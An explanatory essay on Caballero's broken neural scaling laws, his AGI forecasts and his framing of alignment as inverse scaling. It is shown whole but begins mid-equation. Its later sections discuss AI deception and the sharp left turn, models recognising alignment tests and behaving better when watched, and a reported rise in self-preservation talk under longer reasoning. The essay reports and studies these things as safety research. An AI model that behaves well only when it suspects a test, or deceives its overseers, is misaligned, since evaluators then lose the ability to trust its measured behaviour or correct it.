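1 − c1·f·(x/d)^(1/f)

When f = 1, doubling both c1 and d leaves this expression unchanged. So well before either break, a curve with a break at 10^6 and c1 = 0.4 is almost the same as one with a break at 2 × 10^6 and c1 = 0.8. At x = 10^5 the two curves differ by less than 0.1%, but at x = 10^8 they differ by a factor of 3.7. Even when a break is smooth, early data can therefore show that a change is coming without showing how large it will be.

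### Objections on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

One commenter on the LessWrong post wrote that the equation works for a given set of scaling regimes but gives "no predictive ability to determine when the next break will occur". Caballero replied that this depends on f, the parameter for how sharp the break is. He said the equation can predict when the next break will occur if the break is smooth enough, although this requires a very large number of seeds, but not if the break is sharp enough.

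The reply is correct, but it concedes the sharp case, the one that worried Ganguli and Wei. The smooth case is also difficult in practice because it can require many training runs. Caballero said in the interview that the number of seeds can range from ten to thousands. That was practical for addition, where each run took less than two hours on a single GPU, but not for a large language model, which a lab may train only once. According to a footnote in *Ethan Caballero on Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, the method relies heavily on the assumption of enough training runs, and for large language models it was "of purely theoretical interest" as of November 2022. Another footnote describes extrapolating past an extremely sharp break, using only points from before it, as basically intractable.

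Caballero commented that S-shaped curves extrapolate poorly and recommended BNSL instead. Lukas Finnveden then asked on the Alignment Forum whether BNSL roughly amounts to plotting the data on logarithmic axes, finding the last straight segment and extending it. He noted that this would miss a slow shift from one power law to another, and asked how much that matters. Caballero pointed him to the paper's instructions for fitting the curve.

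In the worked example with f = 0.1, the curve is already almost straight at twice the break's x-value, so extending the last segment from there works about as well as fitting the whole equation. With f = 1, the exponent at the break is only 0.3 and still rising toward 0.5. A straight line drawn from x = 10^6 at that slope predicts an error of 0.048 at x = 10^8, while the true value is 0.025. BNSL therefore improves on extending the last segment when the data end partway through a smooth break, but adds little when the last break was sharp and the data extend well past it. Finnveden also worried that the benchmark points under discussion were too noisy for anyone to identify the last segment, and BNSL has the same difficulty.

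### Better data and other signals

Some of the noise may be avoidable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small models are unusually sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each model size, they could not see the scaling law. With 256, the law was accurate, even though they fitted it only to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. An apparent break among small models could therefore reflect poor tuning. But thorough tuning requires more training runs for each point, and Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolating the loss still compounds small errors.

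Another approach is to look inside the model instead of at its scores. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seeds, and tried to predict when each would acquire induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Researchers already knew that induction depends on an attention head that tracks the previous token. The models acquired induction in almost the same order as they formed this head (a rank correlation of 0.977), and the head's formation gave a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of training.

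A scaling equation would have given all 30 models the same forecast, because they were the same size and had the same training settings. Howe's method can tell them apart, and it doesn't require the performance curve to bend first. However, it works only for abilities whose internal precursors researchers have already identified, and Howe tested it only on small models. It also gives warning during a training run, so it is less useful to a lab deciding whether to start one.

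### Breaks in scale and speed-ups over time

A speed-up over time can look like a sharp break without being one. Suppose a lab plots the pretraining loss of its models by date, and the loss starts to fall several times as fast as before, although the lab's compute has kept growing at the same rate. Under standard scaling laws, the fall should slow down instead, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. The lab might therefore conclude that it had passed a sharp break.

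This should not count as evidence for or against BNSL, though. The equation describes how performance changes as a quantity such as compute increases and the training method stays the same. The lab's plot tracks loss over calendar time, and the lab may have changed its methods as well as its scale. A better method moves a lab onto a different scaling curve. If a lab moves to better curves more often, its loss will fall faster over time, even if each curve is a power law with no break.

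A fair test would fit a BNSL to smaller runs of one training method and check its prediction against larger runs of the same method. If better methods caused the speed-up, even a BNSL that passed this test would not have predicted it, because the equation doesn't represent future discoveries.

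## His views on AGI timing and alignment

Caballero's equations describe how one approach to building AI improves with scale, while his argument about AGI concerns which approach will win. He made that argument most fully in his spring 2022 interview with The Inside View and more briefly on his 2023 conference slides. In a second interview with the podcast, in November 2022, he discussed deception and self-improvement.

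His posts on X need more caution than his papers. He offered a $1 billion prize there for "breaking" BNSL, which Rish attributed to a provocative sense of humour. A former moderator of the EleutherAI Discord, a chat server for AI researchers, accused him of habitually making misleading and sometimes false claims about scaling. Rish told sceptics that the BNSL paper was completely serious, and Krueger also vouched for it.

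### The fastest path

Caballero defines AGI, as OpenAI does, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. He argues that several paths could lead to it, but that companies and armies have such huge incentives to take the fastest one that the world will get that one, regardless of what anyone prefers. On the slides, Caballero and colleagues call the fastest path the only one that matters, and say that anyone who wants AGI to be beneficial needs to identify that path as early as possible.

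The fastest path to AGI is then whichever method scales best, which may not be the one that works best today. Suppose one method's error is 0.5·x^(−0.1) and another's is 2·x^(−0.2), where x is compute. At x = 1,000, the second method's error is twice the first's. The curves cross at about x = 1 million, and at 1 billion the second method's error is half the first's. A lab that compared them only at small scale would choose the wrong one, which is why Caballero cares so much about extrapolation.

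Caballero's argument doesn't depend on today's architecture. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes researchers who think world models (systems that learn to predict how their surroundings change) or pure reinforcement learning might be a better path. If one of these scaled better, his argument would favour it.

He then argued that "whoever has the best funding model for supercomputers wins", as long as they are willing to spend the money on one enormous training run. According to Caballero, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan had said that Google and Amazon had at least 10 times the compute of OpenAI or Anthropic but divided it among many teams. Caballero thought the speed of the fastest single supercomputer mattered more than total compute, because the chips training one huge model must constantly exchange data. He guessed that fear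 would motivate the funding, with China perhaps spending $40 billion to train a model on all of YouTube and the US then paying to keep up.

He therefore advises safety researchers to work out which organisation will have the best funding, get as many alignment people into it as possible, and reduce its alignment tax (the extra cost or lost performance of making a system safe).

The first two steps differ, though. The first concerns the fastest path to AGI, while the second, as the slides word it, concerns the fastest path to *maximally beneficial* AGI, which has to scale best on alignment tests as well as capability tests. Competition doesn't obviously select for that, because buyers pay for capabilities, and they pay for alignment only where its absence harms them in ways they notice. So the winning method could scale very well on capabilities and badly on alignment.

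### Whether competition leaves a choice

In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune reasons similarly to Caballero, arguing that humanity will inevitably make self-improving AI, so the best thing to do is work on making it safe.

But competition selects only the fastest path that remains open, and governments can close some paths. Aircraft makers compete hard, but none sells the airliner it could build soonest, because regulators must certify airliners first. Military competition is harder to restrain because no regulator has authority over the rival states. Even so, the US, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963, in the middle of an arms race, to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. They kept testing underground, so the treaty changed the path of the race without ending it, and Caballero's premise rules out such a change.

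His point about supercomputers also weakens his point about competition. If AGI takes a single machine costing tens of billions of dollars, few organisations can build one and outsiders can probably see them doing it. That makes an agreement to slow down easier to verify than if anyone could train AGI in a basement. In the interview, Caballero considered slowing things down by force but not by agreement. When the host, Michaël Trazzi, joked about nuclear weapons, Caballero replied that whoever was on the fastest path would be powerful enough to deter an attack. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has since proposed Plan A, a policy pathway for delaying superintelligence, which he discussed on a Lawfare podcast in August 2026.

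"Competition selects the fastest path" is therefore a prediction about politics, which a scaling curve can't support, though none of this shows that governments will agree to anything. Caballero's practical advice is sounder than this premise, because less burdensome safety methods would help in a race and would also make an agreement easier to join. The premise matters more when a safety researcher is deciding where to work, because joining the leading lab does no harm if the speed of AI development is fixed but may help the lab go faster if it isn't.

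### The 2022 forecast

In spring 2022, Caballero gave 2040 as his median date for AGI and put the chance of it arriving by about 2035 at 10%. Trazzi also asked when Caballero was 90% confident AGI would arrive by, but he didn't give a date.

His main reason was that video scaled much worse than text. He thought a system that could talk but not do robotics would not be AGI. He expected robots to learn from pretraining on YouTube, the largest diverse collection of video, and then to need only a little further training. But he didn't think hardware would improve fast enough to get far along the scaling curve for video within five years.

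Trazzi countered that good coding models would make engineers very productive and speed everything up. Caballero accepted that this could matter if engineers used the models to design better hardware, and noted that Nvidia already used AI in chip design. He concluded that "it may be 10 years, but not five years". Ten years from that conversation is 2032, earlier than the date he had just given a 10% chance, so he either changed his mind a little or meant the numbers as rough estimates.

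Trazzi's argument looks better than Caballero's in late 2026. AI models can complete much longer software tasks than they could in 2022. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the evaluator METR's graph of that trend among the year's main evidence, along with "AI starts to build itself… maybe".

Mathematics also looks like less of an obstacle than it did in 2022. Caballero had understood from slides by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks that mathematics scaled worst of all, so he was surprised when OpenAI's theorem prover solved some olympiad problems in early 2022. He concluded that mathematics would be easier than he had thought, though not easy. 80,000 Hours counts a mathematics breakthrough by OpenAI among the evidence from 2026.

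Video may not be the only route to robotics, since researchers have also used language models to direct robots. But people who follow the subject closely still disagree about the physical side. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debated when AI could sustain itself without any people. Cotra thought this was nearly imminent, while Lee thought it might never happen.

By his own definition, AGI hasn't arrived. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* points to models struggling with complex real-world tasks and describes experiments that try to measure the problem, including a real cafe and shop where AI managers handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork on their own. The "not five years" prediction runs out in spring 2027 and could still be right. A 10% chance by 2035 now looks much too low.

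Some AGI forecasts have been too early, or may prove to be. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 to expect "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains why its author was sceptical. Caballero doesn't appear to have published a forecast since 2022, so there is no way to tell how much his views have changed.

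### Alignment as inverse scaling

Caballero uses Anthropic's definition of alignment, that models should be helpful, honest and harmless. In the spring 2022 interview he then made the stronger claim that "all alignment is inverse scaling problems". Inverse scaling normally means that a measure gets worse as models grow. He uses the term more broadly, for any measure that fails to improve steadily, including one that improves for a long time and then declines.

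His two examples are interpretability (how well people can understand what a model is doing internally) and controllability. CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, became easier to interpret as it grew because its internal concepts made more sense. He expects models to become harder to interpret once their concepts are as far beyond people as calculus is beyond dogs. Controllability might also improve until the system is superintelligent and then fall.

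There would be some warning of such a reversal if it followed the rule that Caballero's group reported in 2026, a falling power law plus a rising one. Suppose the rate at which a model ignores instructions is the sum of a term that falls as x^(−0.1) and one that rises as x^0.2, where x is scale. At a hundredth of the scale where the total starts to rise, the rising term already makes up about 11% of it, and the slope on a log-log plot has flattened from −0.1 to about −0.07. Careful measurements could detect that change. But nobody has shown that controllability follows this rule, and a system that chose to stop obeying once it could get away with it might change much more abruptly.

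The claim is partly true by definition. If a safety measure improves steadily with scale, Caballero can say it was a capability all along. This fits badly with the definition he borrowed, because helpfulness has mostly improved as models have grown.

A serious safety problem can also arise without inverse scaling, if improvement is steady but too slow. If each tenfold increase in compute cuts harmful answers per query by 21%, but use of the model also grows tenfold, the total number of harmful answers still rises almost eightfold.

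The evidence for inverse scaling is mixed. Starting in 2022, the Inverse Scaling Prize rewarded people for finding tasks on which larger language models did worse, and 11 tasks won. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tried those tasks on models trained with about five times as much compute. Only four still showed inverse scaling, and six had become U-shaped, with performance falling and then recovering. They suggested that the U-shaped tasks contain an easier, distracting task, which medium-sized models do instead of the intended one and the largest models can ignore.

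These results support Caballero's insistence on equations that allow a trend to reverse, since extending the early decline would have given the wrong prediction for six of the 11 tasks. They give less support to his picture of alignment, in which things go well and then turn bad, because performance on those six tasks fell and then recovered.

More recent evidence uses a different x-axis, the length of a model's reasoning before it answers. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues built tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy. As they reasoned longer, Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant details, and Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in its own survival. The researchers designed the tasks to bring out failures, so the results show that longer reasoning can do harm, but not how often.

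### Finding a test for deception

Caballero conceded a more basic difficulty, which he credited to Hendrycks and another AI researcher, Jacob Steinhardt. Treating alignment as a scaling problem assumes that someone has a test whose results can be plotted on the y-axis. If a system is trying to deceive people until it is strong enough to act against them, nobody knows which test would reveal it. He said researchers might make progress by looking inside models for the circuits responsible for deception, or by using thought experiments to work out what to test. He said the problem of deceptive AI would probably be "really hard". He placed his optimism closest to that of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, between Eliezer Yudkowsky's pessimism and Sam Altman's confidence.

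Since then the difficulty has become practical, because models can often detect when someone is testing them. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise alignment tests and often identified their exact purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model. The evaluator considered the results unreliable because the model had so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

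Suppose models behave badly 10% of the time when they don't suspect a test and never when they do. If small models recognise 20% of tests and large ones recognise 90%, the measured rate of bad behaviour falls from 8% to 1%, although the large models behave no better in ordinary use. A BNSL fitted to those measurements could extrapolate them perfectly and still be misleading about safety.

So it matters how test recognition scales, and researchers disagree. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it follows a power law in model size across four model families. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested 11 models from three families, covering more sizes per family, and found that recognition sometimes fell or went up and down as size increased, and that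 no single power law fit all the models.

Both used internal signals, and a model can register that it is in a test without acting on it. Manek found that probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, consistently showed stronger signs of test recognition than the model's behaviour did. The cues may also change with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that models with under 14 billion parameters mostly spot tests by their format, and that this starts to change among the largest of them. On 200 prompts that the models were especially likely to recognise as tests, rewriting the prompts and adjusting the models' internal activity changed their behaviour in about 71% of cases. That helps, but an evaluator who can't tell what happened in the other 29% still can't trust the scores on the y-axis.

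### Sharp left turns and self-improvement

In the November 2022 interview, Caballero and Trazzi discussed the sharp left turn, a scenario in which a system's capabilities suddenly outrun its alignment. Caballero thought BNSL might predict one if the break was smooth enough. Trazzi objected that if a forecast needs training runs close to the break, those runs might already produce a deceptive system. Caballero found this plausible but replied that the change doesn't become dramatic until after the break, and that with enough compute to run a huge number of seeds, the forecast wouldn't need data points from beyond it.

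His own addition experiment makes this less reassuring, because with real training runs he needed data points from well past the break. If a dangerous ability behaved the same way, a lab could forecast its growth only after building systems that already had it.

He was more relaxed about recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. He expected a "sinister stumble" to come first, a failed early attempt at deception that people notice. He argued that a system wouldn't deceive perfectly the first time and that people would still be involved. People check on even a trillion-parameter model's training run every few days because it costs so much.

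He also had technical reasons. Spreading one training run across many separate servers was inefficient, so a system that got hold of more servers could run more copies of itself but couldn't train much faster. He acknowledged that this would change if researchers could train models separately and merge what each had learned. He expected abrupt but limited software improvements first, then more gradual hardware improvements with a much higher ceiling.

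The weak point is that the engineers he described were checking for crashes and runs that had gone off course, which wouldn't reveal that a model was lying. Models that talk openly about being tested are perhaps a mild version of the visible early failure he expected, but in the outside evaluator's case, noticing the problem didn't solve it.

### Whether better forecasts help safety

Trazzi also asked whether Caballero's research might do harm by speeding up AI. Caballero answered that alignment can't make lasting progress without good forecasts of downstream performance. Without the right equation, for example, nobody knows whether a method that reduces inverse scaling in small models will still work at a trillion parameters. Trazzi replied that Kaplan or someone else would find the equations anyway. Caballero doubted it because Anthropic's researchers had just published a paper calling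 specific abilities unpredictable.

This shows that alignment researchers need forecasts, but not that they gain more from them than capabilities researchers do. Caballero's slides suggest the opposite, since they list compute as the probable bottleneck for capabilities, and data and measurement as the probable bottleneck for alignment. A lab with plenty of capability benchmarks can immediately use a better equation to decide how to use its compute. Someone studying deception first has to find a valid test to get data to fit the equation to.
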